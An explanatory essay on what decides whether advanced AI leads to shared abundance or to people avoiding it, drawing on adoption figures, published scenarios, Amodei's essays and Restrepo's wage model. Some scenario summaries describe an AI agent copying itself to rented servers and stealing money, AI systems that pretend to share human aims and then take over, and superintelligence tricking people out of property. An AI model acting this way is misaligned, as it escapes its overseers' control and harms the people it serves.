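# What decides whether advanced AI leads to broad abundance or to people avoiding it

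## What abundance and avoidance mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter, reading a medical scan or writing a program. If it keeps improving, a society could come to live largely on what AI systems produce. Discussions of that prospect often focus on either abundance, in which goods and services become so cheap that nearly everyone lives as only the well-off did before, or avoidance, in which a large part of the population wants little to do with AI systems and restricts, refuses or moves away from them. Both can happen at once in the same country, or even the same household.

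### Four terms

Abundance means that nearly everyone can have, at little cost, the goods, services and care that only the well-off could afford before. For example, rich families have long paid for private tutors, which most others could not afford, and a free AI tutor would give any child something similar. But one free service does not make a society abundant, because a family with a free tutor may still struggle to pay the rent or find a nurse for a grandparent.

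AI provision means the supply of goods, services or income mainly by AI systems and the machines they run. The free tutor is one example. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) lists more modest examples already in use: faster medical screening, better weather forecasts for farmers, and help for teachers preparing lessons. In most of these, a person still does the main job and AI assists, so they are early steps towards AI provision. The newspaper Oman Observer reports a larger hope that costly medical, legal, educational and agricultural services will reach billions of people who lack them. The definition includes income because a state could tax AI companies and pay the proceeds to its citizens, who would then live partly on AI provision even if they never used a chatbot.

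Avoidance means that people deliberately limit, refuse or leave AI systems, alone or together. A patient who insists on a human doctor when an AI system would be quicker and cheaper is avoiding AI. Exclusion means going without AI or its benefits because of price, law, location or lack of skill. People who can't use a free AI tutor because their village has no internet connection are excluded from AI rather than avoiding it.

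Counting users does not distinguish people who avoid AI from people who lack access to it. The broadest international count, in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request. In the first quarter of 2026, that share was 27.5% in the Global North, a loose name for the richer countries, and 15.4% in the Global South. Internet access was 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. Lack of access therefore explains much of the low use in the South, where about a third of people had no connection, but it cannot explain all of it. Dividing AI use by internet access gives roughly 31 AI users for every 100 people online in the North and 23 in the South, though this is crude because the internet figures cover all ages. The gap between the regions is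 smaller by this measure but does not disappear, and in both regions most people with a connection did not use AI.

Such data cannot show why these people did not use AI. Some object to it, some lack the skill, and some have never seen a use for it, which is neither avoidance nor exclusion. The same uncertainty arises within rich countries. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that usage averages 32.9% in metropolitan counties and is well below that in rural ones. Poor broadband, a shortage of office jobs or dislike of AI could each produce that pattern, and only surveys that ask people for their reasons can distinguish between these causes.

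### Three forms of avoidance

The simplest form of avoidance is one person limiting their own use of AI. Someone might use it to fill in a tax return but never to write to a friend, or might switch off the assistant in a word processor. This is easy as long as the older way is still available. A patient who wants a human doctor needs a clinic that still employs one, and the clinic may stop employing one if enough other patients are content with the AI system. So individual avoidance depends on what other people choose, even when it looks like a private decision.

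An institution or a state can also ban a use of AI. A school may forbid chatbots in examinations, or a legislature may rule that no AI system can make the final decision on a disability claim. With a ban, people who want to avoid AI don't each have to refuse it on their own. But the ban also binds people who would gladly have used AI, so a law that counts as avoidance for the majority who voted for it can be exclusion for the minority who voted against it.

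The most demanding form of avoidance is living in a separate community, or no-AI zone, whose members produce and trade among themselves without AI. They need land, tools, and people who still know how to teach and heal, and they give up whatever AI has made cheaper outside. The separation can be partial. A village could keep AI out of its school and workshops and still buy a medicine that researchers designed with AI. Children who grow up in the zone did not choose it, and whether they are avoiding AI or going without it depends a good deal on whether they can leave.

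### Two questions

Whether the gains from AI reach most people is a separate question from whether people accept AI systems. The first concerns incomes, prices and public services, and the second concerns what people think of AI and what they do about it.

A person can gain from AI without using it. Someone who refuses every AI system still eats cheaper food if AI has cut the cost of growing it, and a landowner who dislikes AI could live well by leasing a field to a company that builds data centres. Conversely, a clerk may use AI all day because the employer requires it, on the same wage as before. Using AI also doesn't necessarily mean accepting it. 林 (2026), in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, an article for a Taiwanese news site, points out that Google has built its AI model Gemini into its search engine, browser, phones and office software, so people come across it without downloading anything.

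In arguments about the first question, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all economically valuable work that people do. Compute is the computing power available to run AI systems, which economic models treat as an input like labour or land. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The worry is that if AGI arrived and employers could rent compute instead of hiring people, total output might soar while the labour share fell. People with nothing to sell except their work would then need some other way to get a share of the output.

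People in different countries may miss out for different reasons. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), generative AI puts 14.2% of existing jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. These are estimates of risk, and employers may never automate some of those jobs. Together with the figures on internet access, they suggest that the more immediate danger is lost wages in rich countries and lack of access in poor ones.

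Each question has a rough yes or no, which gives four combinations.

| | Most people use AI | Many people limit, refuse or leave AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The gains reach most people** | Shared abundance with general use. Children have free AI tutors, families can afford care, and few people object to the systems. | Shared abundance with many abstainers. Low prices and public payments reach everyone, while many people keep human doctors and teachers or live apart. |
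| **The gains stay narrow** | Near-universal use with narrow gains. Almost everyone has a chatbot and relies on it, but housing and care cost as much as ever and most of the new income goes to a few owners. | Narrow gains with wide avoidance. A small group grows rich from AI, and many others ban it, boycott it or withdraw from it. |

Usage figures would misrepresent countries in the off-diagonal cells. A country where nearly everybody uses AI but hardly anybody is better off would rank near the top for adoption, while one that shares its gains well and lets people keep their human doctors might rank low. Exclusion has no column of its own, because people without access have made no choice about AI, but it usually moves a country towards the bottom row. The cells are matters of degree, and a country could be in one cell for medicine and another for schooling.

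### AI in late 2026

By late 2026 more than a billion people use AI systems, which now carry out long tasks as well as answer questions. The change has gone furthest in software. Microsoft describes tools that write, test and correct code over many steps with little human help, and that direct other AI agents, programs that act on their own towards a goal. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, monthly code changes associated with such agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Models now score above 90% on Japanese professional examinations where earlier ones scored about 51%, and Gemini can operate more than 40 apps by itself on Android phones, as 林 reports. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) puts OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT at about 1.2 billion users a week and Gemini at more than 1 billion a month. OpenAI has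 said that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five on Google, though Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) notes that the company has not explained the comparison. Most working-age people still do not use AI. A Chinese report on Microsoft's second-quarter update, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), puts the share who do at 18.8% worldwide, with more than 70% in the United Arab Emirates and 33.0% in the United States.

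These counts do not fit together well. Roughly 5.3 billion people are aged 15 to 64, so 18.8% of them is about a billion users across all generative AI products. ChatGPT alone had more than 900 million weekly users in February and passed a billion in August, which would leave surprisingly few people who use only its rivals. Users outside the age range and people with several accounts may explain some of the mismatch. Microsoft's estimate may also be too low, because it extrapolates from activity on the company's own platforms, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns of limited coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China. None of the totals measures how much people rely on AI, and Gemini's monthly figure includes anyone who opened the app once that month.

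### Why the early period might matter

Attention matters now because habits, laws and ownership are still forming. The best large-scale evidence on habits comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in the results. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which draws on aggregated data from individual accounts, reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. The data cover people who chose to use ChatGPT and do not measure how hard they would find it to stop.

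Habits may also be forming in more places at once than they did with older technologies. The World Bank estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. This comparison somewhat overstates how quickly AI is spreading, because chatbots rely on an internet that took decades to build, and website visits are a much weaker sign of change than a power station or a railway. Still, a government that wants rules in place before most of its citizens have settled habits has less time than earlier governments had.

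Many of those rules do not exist yet or are untested in court, including those on who pays when an AI system misses a tumour and whether a patient has any right to see a human doctor. Hospitals and insurers will organise around whichever rules come first, and legislators who wanted to change the rules later would have to undo those arrangements. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* quotes an author of the World Bank's report as saying of developing countries, "The window to get this right is narrow."

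Ownership is already concentrated but still unsettled. ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude together drew 91.4% of visits to generative AI websites in October 2026, according to Similarweb figures that 林 reports, which exclude phone apps. The World Bank counts market concentration among the risks that weak governance could make worse. But positions within that small group changed quickly, with Gemini's share of visits rising from 13.6% to 24.2% in a year and Claude's from 2.3% to 11.5%.

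Early patterns among countries have not been very stable either. South Korea went from 30.7% of working-age people using AI in the second half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026, and Microsoft credits better performance in local languages for part of the growth across Asia. A country can evidently catch up within a year when the product improves. It is much less clear whether a country or a person can go back as easily, since early choices may affect which options remain later.

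### Four views

People who expect growth to decide the matter argue that AI will raise output and lower prices so much that most people will share in abundance, whoever owns the AI systems. Others think the outcome depends on ownership, meaning who controls the AI systems, the compute and the political power that goes with them. Defenders of selective refusal hold that people have good reasons to use AI for some purposes and not others, or not to use it at all. A fourth group expects diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users through firms, households and countries, to be slow and partial, so that for a long time neither general abundance nor mass avoidance would describe how most people live.

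## What published scenarios say separates the two outcomes

A scenario is a story about how the future might go, usually written to help people think through a decision. AI scenarios often tell the same story twice with different endings, and what changes between the two versions is in effect the writers' answer to what decides the outcome.

### Ownership in *Manna*

*Manna*, a 2003 short novel by Marshall Brain, is the plainest example. It imagines an America where management software and then robots take over tens of millions of low-paid jobs. The government replaces welfare payments with direct housing and food, which cost less, and moves recipients into windowless brown blocks made of a cheap material called terrafoam. Each five-by-ten-foot room has a bed and a television. The food is acceptable and the robots are polite. Residents can walk outside, but robots turn back anyone who goes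 too far and sedate anyone who keeps going. In practice residents cannot move out, because they would first need a means of support and there are no jobs.

These people get nearly everything they eat and use from AI-run machines, but they don't live in abundance. A wealthy few control the land, the businesses, the army and which candidates run in elections.

The novel's other country is the Australia Project. Its founder sells a billion shares at $1,000 each, buys 1.5 million square miles of outback and fills it with automated factories. Every shareholder gets 1,000 credits a week, a home costs 100 to 500 credits, and nobody has to work. A recruiter tells the narrator that the barracks exist because a small group in America owns all the resources, which leaves everyone else at its mercy. Surveillance is nearly total in both countries, so Brain evidently does not think privacy decides the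 outcome.

Brain's second assumption is that America's robot owners won't provide for everyone else, even though the project's finances imply that they easily could. Its founder makes a billion people self-sufficient for about $600 billion, or $600 each. If robots can keep someone in comfort for life on that single outlay, America's owners could do the same for everybody at trivial cost to themselves. The narrator's roommate Burt explains why they don't bother by pointing out that Americans with swimming pools had done little for the billions of people living on a dollar or two a day. People end up in the barracks because of this indifference and because elections no longer work, as much as because of who owns the robots. Voters with real power could have taxed the same owners and used the money to move people out.

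Timing also matters. The narrator gets out because his father bought two shares years earlier, and Burt gets out using the spare. Residents whose families bought none can't leave this way.

Once in Australia, the narrator moves to a village modelled on colonial Williamsburg, where people build their own houses, grow their own food and trade simple crafts. Brain puts avoidance inside abundance, as one of thousands of ways of life that the system can supply. The avoidance is limited, because everyone who joins the project must sign nine principles, including "Nothing is anonymous" and "Obey the rules". The narrator also has an implant that replaces three vertebrae and carries every signal between brain and body. Robot referees use these implants to monitor what people see and feel, and can disconnect the brain from the muscles when they expect someone to break a rule. A guide offers the implant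 as a choice, but residents shop and make calls through it, and the narrator's room has no phone or screen. Before Burt has an implant, the guide has to go through a friend standing next to him to ask him something. The villager can leave the implant idle for days, though the referees presumably keep watching.

### Property and prohibition in Tegmark's list

The physicist Max Tegmark set out twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. The futures differ mainly in whether anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), who controls it, and what rules govern property. In some, people lose control altogether, and AI kills them, replaces them or keeps a few like animals in a zoo.

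In the egalitarian utopia, society abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income, much as in Brain's Australia. In the libertarian utopia, humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live together peacefully because they all respect property rights. Tegmark divides the land into machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones. Human labour no longer limits production, so goods become cheap and land becomes very valuable by comparison. Anyone with a plot to sell or lease to the machines can live well without using AI.

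Private property leads to barracks in *Manna*, but in Tegmark's scenario it lets people avoid advanced AI and still live comfortably. The outcome depends on who starts out owning something the machines' owners will pay for. A tenant with only labour to sell gets no such income. Tegmark also doubts that the arrangement would last. Superintelligent machines could seize human property or trick people into signing it away, and a human-only zone would be secure only as long as its neighbours respected its border.

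Of Tegmark's scenarios, reversion comes closest to a whole society avoiding advanced AI. People return to a pre-technological life like that of the Amish, so nobody builds superintelligence. Nearly everyone would have to take part, because a single country that kept developing technology could build it alone. People who still wanted something that reversion ruled out, such as a modern hospital, could not have it.

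Two other scenarios on the list stop superintelligence by different means. In one, which Tegmark calls 1984, a human surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research. In the other, a single superintelligence acts as a gatekeeper that prevents rivals and otherwise does as little as possible, leaving people with helper robots slightly less intelligent than themselves. All three scenarios need a way to enforce the refusal, whether by giving up the tools, watching everyone, or handing the job to a machine. Enforcing it on that scale takes much more power than a village needs to keep AI out of its own workshops.

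### Ten endings from a policy exercise

*The future of AI*, written for policymakers by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, presents a far more detailed set of five scenarios. They differ in whether AI speeds up its own development or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two endings, and the event that separates them is often something other than these two variables.

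In the Big AI scenario, a few American companies sell AI agents that do most office tasks under human supervision. Both endings begin with an American rule against large open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In the first ending, the rule applies mainly at home. Europe responds by requiring that publicly funded models be open, and a European company builds a competitive one. People who dislike the American products can often switch. In the second ending, the rule also bars cloud providers from hosting the training of such models abroad, and Washington threatens tighter controls on chip exports to enforce it. Europe never gets a real alternative, so office workers have to use the American tools. When European regulators refuse to give way, the American companies begin suspending their services.

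Growth picks up modestly in both endings, so the main difference is whether customers can switch AI suppliers. That difference comes from a legal detail that few customers would have noticed at the time. But even in the happier ending, some employers require staff to use agents for all their work, and being able to choose a European brand would not help a clerk who wanted to avoid AI.

Another scenario, Diplomacy, includes large-scale avoidance of AI. In late 2027 a popular AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 through scams and small cryptocurrency thefts. The sum is tiny, but the incident frightens people who had paid little attention to researchers' warnings. "AI-refusers", previously a small group, grow to millions. They form communities around using as little AI as possible, hold gatherings without technology and support businesses that guarantee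 human-only service. Automation still becomes visible in national economic figures.

In the Centre for Future Generations' scenario, avoidance spreads after an accident because people fear what the systems might do next. Those who refuse AI need not be poor or excluded. This mechanism does not appear in *Manna*, and it would need a different remedy, since a larger share of the profits would not reassure someone who thinks the product is dangerous.

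Diplomacy's two endings differ mainly in whether safety research succeeds. In one, researchers learn to detect when an AI system is deceiving them. Governments then agree a treaty that licenses advanced AI and imposes a 25% tax, which they share among member countries according to population and need. World growth reaches 7% a year, unemployment rises in places with weak labour protections, and governments turn from retraining to large-scale redistribution. In the other ending, safety research falls behind, trust recovers slowly, and the United States and China drift back into competition. Neither ending returns to the people who refused AI earlier in the scenario. With growth at 7%, human-only shops might have become a luxury or a subsidised public service, or they might have disappeared.

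The scenario in which AI improves itself fastest ends with the most abundance. By 2032 economies are growing at double-digit rates, most countries pay a universal basic income, and robots do much of the physical work. Many people have also partly withdrawn from civic life, because they can no longer follow or influence events and because the AI developers' entertainment businesses keep them occupied. This is close to what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as institutions come to rely on AI. These people still use AI, so their withdrawal from politics isn't avoidance of the technology.

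The alternative ending has the same history up to 2030. Most of the AI systems then turn out to have only pretended to share human aims, and they take over. The surviving humans live in comfortable enclaves that they are not allowed to leave. Nobody in the story discovers the pretence in time, and once the systems run everything, it makes no difference who owns AI or how many people refuse it. If this is right, the argument about abundance and avoidance depends on first settling the technical question of whether AI systems share human aims.

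In one ending among the remaining scenarios, most people get cheap, useful AI because progress stalls. Investors lose interest in giant models, open models keep prices low, and people have time to adapt. In an arms-race scenario, governments severely restrict commercial AI because they cannot distinguish ordinary use from secret military development. This excludes the public from systems that could have transformed the economy.

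### Experts on who will refuse

For a 2026 report, the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University asked hundreds of experts how people would embrace, resist or struggle with AI. In one of the report's essays on inequality, Bar-Zeev (2026), a veteran developer of virtual and augmented reality, predicts that people will divide into three groups. People in the first group build their lives around AI, using digital copies of themselves and delegating decisions to machines. Those in the second adopt AI only once it has proved useful to others or become impossible to avoid. Those in the third reject it completely in favour of human company and control over their own lives.

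In Bar-Zeev's scenario, the outcome depends on the relative sizes of the groups, which are expected to differ between countries and cultures. A large middle group would keep the peace. If enthusiasts or refusers outnumbered it, serious conflict could follow, and eventually a permanent split resembling a caste system. Refusers would cope best if the technology failed, but while it works they may be shut out of things as ordinary as shopping, so refusing becomes a greater disadvantage as other people adopt AI.

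*The Great Divide*, the Imagining the Digital Future Center chapter that collects these essays, also includes one in which the Mexican philosopher Fabio Morandín Ahuerma divides people into three groups. One minority uses AI deliberately to think better, another resists it, and the majority slides into "passive dependence", leaving memory and judgement to systems it does not understand. This majority could be largely the same people as Bar-Zeev's sensible late adopters. If so, the two essays differ on whether these people choose AI because it works or have stopped deciding, and neither offers data to settle it. Morandín Ahuerma also counts people who lack access among the resisters, which merges exclusion with avoidance, a distinction the chapter's introduction maintains.

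Russ White, a long-time designer of internet infrastructure, emphasises groups more than individuals. In White's essay, the best outcome is for communities to set their own boundaries on when and how they use AI. White also expects AI systems to remain unreliable and biased even as they come to control access to work and relationships. On that view, people might need to organise against AI even if it never delivered much abundance.

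An older essay in the same university's collections makes refusal itself the variable. Written in November 2023 for a report on life in 2040, the Imagining the Digital Future Center essay asks whether humans can say no to AI and whether AI can say no to humans. Saying no to AI requires that people can see where it affects their lives and have some choice about it. An AI system says no when it recognises that an instruction would break the law or violate someone's rights and declines to carry it out, as American soldiers learn to refuse illegal orders. The two questions produce four futures:

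- In Careful Choices, both can refuse. The essay treats this as the healthiest future.
- In AI as Infrastructure, people can refuse but AI obeys every order, so it has a role like that of corporations today, influential but largely subject to human decisions.
- In Angel on the King's Shoulder, AI can refuse but ordinary people cannot, and rulers use it as an ethical adviser.
- In And Then It Got Worse, neither can refuse. The essay calls this "depressingly close" to conditions in the 2020s.

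The essay predicts that people who have little control over AI will become hostile toward the systems, although the fault would lie with the institutions that decided how to use them. This suggests that taking away the option to refuse could produce more avoidance later. However, the first question combines two conditions that don't always occur together. For example, a patient may know that an AI system read the scan but have no other hospital to go to.

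The table compares the main scenarios. "Unclear" means that the scenario does not settle the point.

| Scenario | Factor varied | Who holds power | Can people refuse AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in *Manna* | Ownership of land and robots | A wealthy few | No |
| Australia in *Manna* | Ownership of land and robots | Equal shareholders, with robot referees | In daily life, but not the rules or the monitoring |
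| Egalitarian utopia | Property rules | No class of owners | Unclear |
| Libertarian utopia | Property rules | Owners, both human and machine | Yes, if they own land |
| Reversion | Whether society keeps advanced technology | Whoever enforces the change | Everyone must |
| Big AI, first ending | Reach of American limits on open models | American companies with a European rival | They can change supplier, but some jobs require AI |
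| Big AI, second ending | Reach of American limits on open models | A few American companies | Hardly, in office work |
| Diplomacy, treaty ending | Success of safety research | Treaty governments and licensed companies | Millions do before the treaty; unclear afterwards |
| Fast self-improvement, abundant ending | Whether AI systems share human aims | Largely the AI systems | Unclear |
| Three groups | Relative size of the groups | Possibly the enthusiasts | Yes, at a rising cost |
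| Careful Choices | Whether people and AI can each refuse | People, through open institutions | Yes |

### Coherent stories and likely ones

Ownership decides the outcome in *Manna* because its author wrote it that way. Neither a novel nor a think tank's timeline can be evidence that ownership would have the same effect in a real country. A good scenario can, however, refute a claim that an outcome is impossible. Anyone who holds that enormous output must lead to shared abundance has to explain what rules out the terrafoam blocks where *Manna* houses the unemployed. "Voters would not allow it" is a reasonable answer, but it depends on whether voters will keep their power.

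Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable. If a scenario has ten turns, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. The Centre for Future Generations offers its scenarios as starting points for testing policies and gives no probabilities for them. In its stalled-progress scenario, AI capabilities level off by late 2026, which has not happened. The idea that slower progress gives people more time to adapt could still hold, because it doesn't depend on that date.

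Writers' interests shape these scenarios. A European think tank writing for European officials naturally makes Europe's choices matter, and several of its advisers work on forecasts of very rapid AI progress. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines the same problem in three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, warns of extinction unless governments can halt development. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen promises material abundance if regulators stay out of the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harm to marginalised communities, wants those communities to direct research and be free to reject a technology altogether, and its manifesto is the only one of the three that makes refusal central.

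Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three texts treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy, which leaves little room for more modest options. They examine only one text from each camp, so their analysis shows little about how far the camp's other members agree. Their charge of determinism is also too broad, since almost any warning, including a correct one, takes the form "this will happen unless we act". The charge fits best where a manifesto allows only one remedy. A story with two endings can lead readers into the same mistake, because it can make one law or one company's decision look like the only thing that could have gone differently.

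The more serious weakness, for the question of avoidance, is that little of this work considers how large numbers of people might avoid AI and affect everyone else by doing so. Brain represents avoidance with one contented villager, and the millions of refusers in Diplomacy drop out of the story before the end. Bar-Zeev recognizes that refusers could find it hard to shop but does not ask how many of them it would take to keep a shop open. If a tenth of a town's customers insisted on a human cashier, some shop would probably employ one, but if only one in a thousand did, perhaps none would.

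## The case that growth will bring abundance to most people

People who expect growth to decide the outcome think most customers will accept a cheaper AI service once it plainly works, so they would not worry much about whether some businesses keep human staff. They also think cheaper services are how ordinary people get richer. Much of the price of an operation or a bridge pays for the time of people who trained for years. They argue that both will get cheaper if AI can supply the same expertise for the cost of running some chips. AI would also help researchers develop new medicines and production methods sooner, which would bring down other costs.

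### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the fullest popular statement of this view. Amodei runs Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, so his business benefits when the argument convinces readers. He admits there that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits.

Amodei assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is hard to say how much it could speed up progress, because intelligence is only one input. For example, a biologist who must wait a month for cells to grow gains little from thinking faster. Missing data, chaotic systems, physical laws, and people's rules and habits also slow progress. Amodei expects AI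 to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by designing laboratory tests that replace slow animal experiments.

Amodei's main example is biology. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. Some of them could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. If a shortage of talent caused delays like that, more talent would shorten them. He guesses that the rate of discovery could rise at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He doubts that a century's progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

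CRISPR may also have been delayed because other tools had to mature first, and extra talent would have helped less with that. The evidence is better for software. In his later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the leading AI companies' code. But a programmer can test a program in seconds, so most of the limits Amodei lists don't apply to software, and its progress is a poor guide to how fast cures would come.

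A cure also has to reach people. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Amodei says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI made rich countries richer while doing little for poor ones. He takes hope from the eradication of smallpox and from mobile phones, which spread through Africa without charity. Within rich countries, he expects competition to lower prices and voters to demand access. He thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives.

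His "dream scenario" for developing countries is growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. If the population stayed the same, that rate would raise income per person from $2,000 to about $5,000 in five years and about $12,400 in ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's, and reaching it would require sustaining twice the growth rate of the East Asian economies he takes as his precedent.

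Amodei is less sure of this than his admirers tend to be. He is more confident that AI can invent technologies than that it can fix inequality or make poor countries grow, and he presents the dream scenario as a goal to work towards. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word warning about AI's dangers (Fortune, 2026). In it, he describes his earlier essay as a picture of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks.

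### People who opt out

The last step in the argument is that people will accept AI. Amodei thinks that movements against technology have been "more bark than bite", since most people complain about a new technology but adopt it when the choice is theirs. His example of a technology that society did hold back is nuclear power, where the decision was political. If he is right, individual avoidance of AI would mostly fade, and bans would limit its use more than personal refusals would.

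Amodei still worries that some people might miss out because they turn down what AI offers, as some turn down vaccines. If the people who are worst at making decisions refuse tools that would help them decide better, they fall further behind and become more likely to make another bad decision. He fears that this cycle could end in a "dystopian underclass". Because he thinks it would be wrong to force anyone to use AI, he proposes improving public understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help. He also suspects that the problem will shrink with time.

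The cycle can affect only benefits that each person has to accept individually, such as a treatment or an AI adviser, not those that arrive through lower prices. Amodei also treats refusal mainly as a mistake, but it is not always one. A patient may understand the science and still distrust an AI adviser because its owner earns money from the advice, and more teaching would not change that patient's mind.

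How far people who refuse AI would fall behind depends on what they give up. Amodei does not estimate the loss, but the economist Pascual Restrepo has a model that can be used to calculate it.

### Work that people or compute can do

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines what happens to output and wages in the long run if AGI exists and compute keeps growing. Restrepo teaches at Yale and discloses that he has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

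In the model, either people or compute can do any kind of work, including physical work, because computers can control machines. Each task has its own exchange rate, the amount of compute needed to replace one unit of human work. The rate may be very high for tasks that are hard for machines, but AGI means it is always finite. Restrepo also assumes that the stock of compute grows without limit and that markets are competitive, so each worker earns what their work adds to output.

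He divides work into two kinds. The economy needs ever more "bottleneck" work to keep growing, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping order. "Supplementary" work, such as crafts, hospitality or customer support, is valuable, but growth can continue with a fixed amount of it.

If people alone did some of the bottleneck work, their fixed number would eventually limit output. As compute grows, it therefore becomes worthwhile to use some of it on every bottleneck. After that, adding compute is enough to raise output, and output grows at the same rate as compute. People alone may still do some supplementary jobs, because compute is more valuable elsewhere.

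A worker's value then depends on how much compute they save. No employer would pay a person more than the cost of the compute that could do the same job, and this caps wages in supplementary work too. Output keeps rising while wages stay below the cap, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero and most income goes to whoever owns the compute.

Restrepo also models a case in which AI does scientific research, which is close to what Amodei describes. Better technology makes each unit of compute produce more, so output grows faster than compute. Output grows at 1 + 1/β times the growth rate of compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 10% a year, output grows by 15%.

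### An economy with two tasks

A small example shows where the cap on wages comes from. Suppose output is √(amount of task 1 × amount of task 2). There are 100 workers, and each can do one unit of either task. Without AI, output is highest when 50 people work on each task. Output is then √(50 × 50) = 50, and each worker earns 0.5.

Now suppose that one unit of compute can replace a unit of task 1, while a unit of task 2 takes four.

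| Units of compute | Who does the work | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Workers do both tasks | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | Compute does task 1, workers do task 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | Compute does task 1, workers do task 2 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 39,600 | Compute does task 1 and most of task 2 | 10,000 | 1 | 1% |

The first 100 units of compute push workers out of task 1 and into task 2, and the wage stays at 0.5. Between 100 and 400 units, the wage rises because only people do task 2, and each unit of it becomes more valuable as compute supplies more of task 1. This resembles earlier waves of automation, when machines took over part of the work and people earned more from the rest.

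At 400 units of compute, it becomes worthwhile to use some for task 2 as well. Eight more units, split evenly between the tasks, provide four units of task 1 and one of task 2, which adds 2 to output. Each unit of compute is therefore worth 0.25. A worker who does a unit of task 2 saves four units of compute, worth 1, so the wage stops rising at 1. By the time there are 39,600 units of compute, output is 200 times what it was before AI, but the wage has only doubled.

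Workers in this economy end up better off than before AI even if they own no compute, which supports a modest version of the claim that growth helps most people. Whether most people reach abundance depends on who gets the 99% of income that doesn't go to wages. If everyone owned an equal share of the compute, each worker would have an income of 100, compared with 1 from wages alone.

The labour share could take decades to fall that far. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain about 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, matching eight billion people would take at least 80,000 times the world's present computing capacity. To push the labour share down to 1%, capacity would have to grow to between 8 million and 800 million times its present level, which would take about 23 to 30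 years if it doubled every year. It would take less time if AI could replace a person with less computing than a brain uses.

### The no-AI zone as a floor under wages

Restrepo states in Proposition 6 that total wages can never fall below their level before AI. In his proof, a representative group of workers moves to a "no-AGI zone", where they produce things exactly as people did before AI and earn what they used to earn. A competitive economy already has people working where they add the most to output, so the move cannot raise total output. Workers outside the zone earn what they add to output, so their wages must be at least as high as what they could earn inside it.

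Suppose ten workers leave the two-task economy with 39,600 units of compute. Five do each task, and together the ten produce 5. The economy they left loses the 10 they were earning there. Leaving halves their income, but they are no poorer than before AI. The result holds even if nobody leaves.

This gives a rough answer to Amodei's worry about people who opt out. In the example, they fall behind the people who stay but don't become poorer than their grandparents were. The gap is much wider if everyone outside the zone receives an equal share of the income from compute and people in the zone lose theirs. People in the zone would then live on 0.5 while their former neighbours had 100. If they kept their shares, they would have 99.5.

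Proposition 6 covers only total wages, so individual workers can still lose. If 50 people in the example could do only task 1 and the other 50 only task 2, then once compute was plentiful, each task 1 worker would earn 0.25 and each task 2 worker would earn 1. Total wages would rise from 50 to 62.5, but the task 1 workers would lose half their pay. They could not restore it by moving to the zone on their own, because production there also requires someone to do task 2. A pair with one worker of each kind would produce 1 in the zone, and the task 2 worker could already earn that much outside. For the same reason, a translator whose pay had collapsed would struggle to persuade a surgeon to join the zone.

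The proof also relies on constant returns to scale, meaning that a tenth of the people with a tenth of everything else produce a tenth of the output. This assumption is reasonable for a zone with millions of members. But a village of 1,000 is too small to run a medical school or make its own scanners, so its members would probably be poorer than people were before AI unless they traded with the outside.

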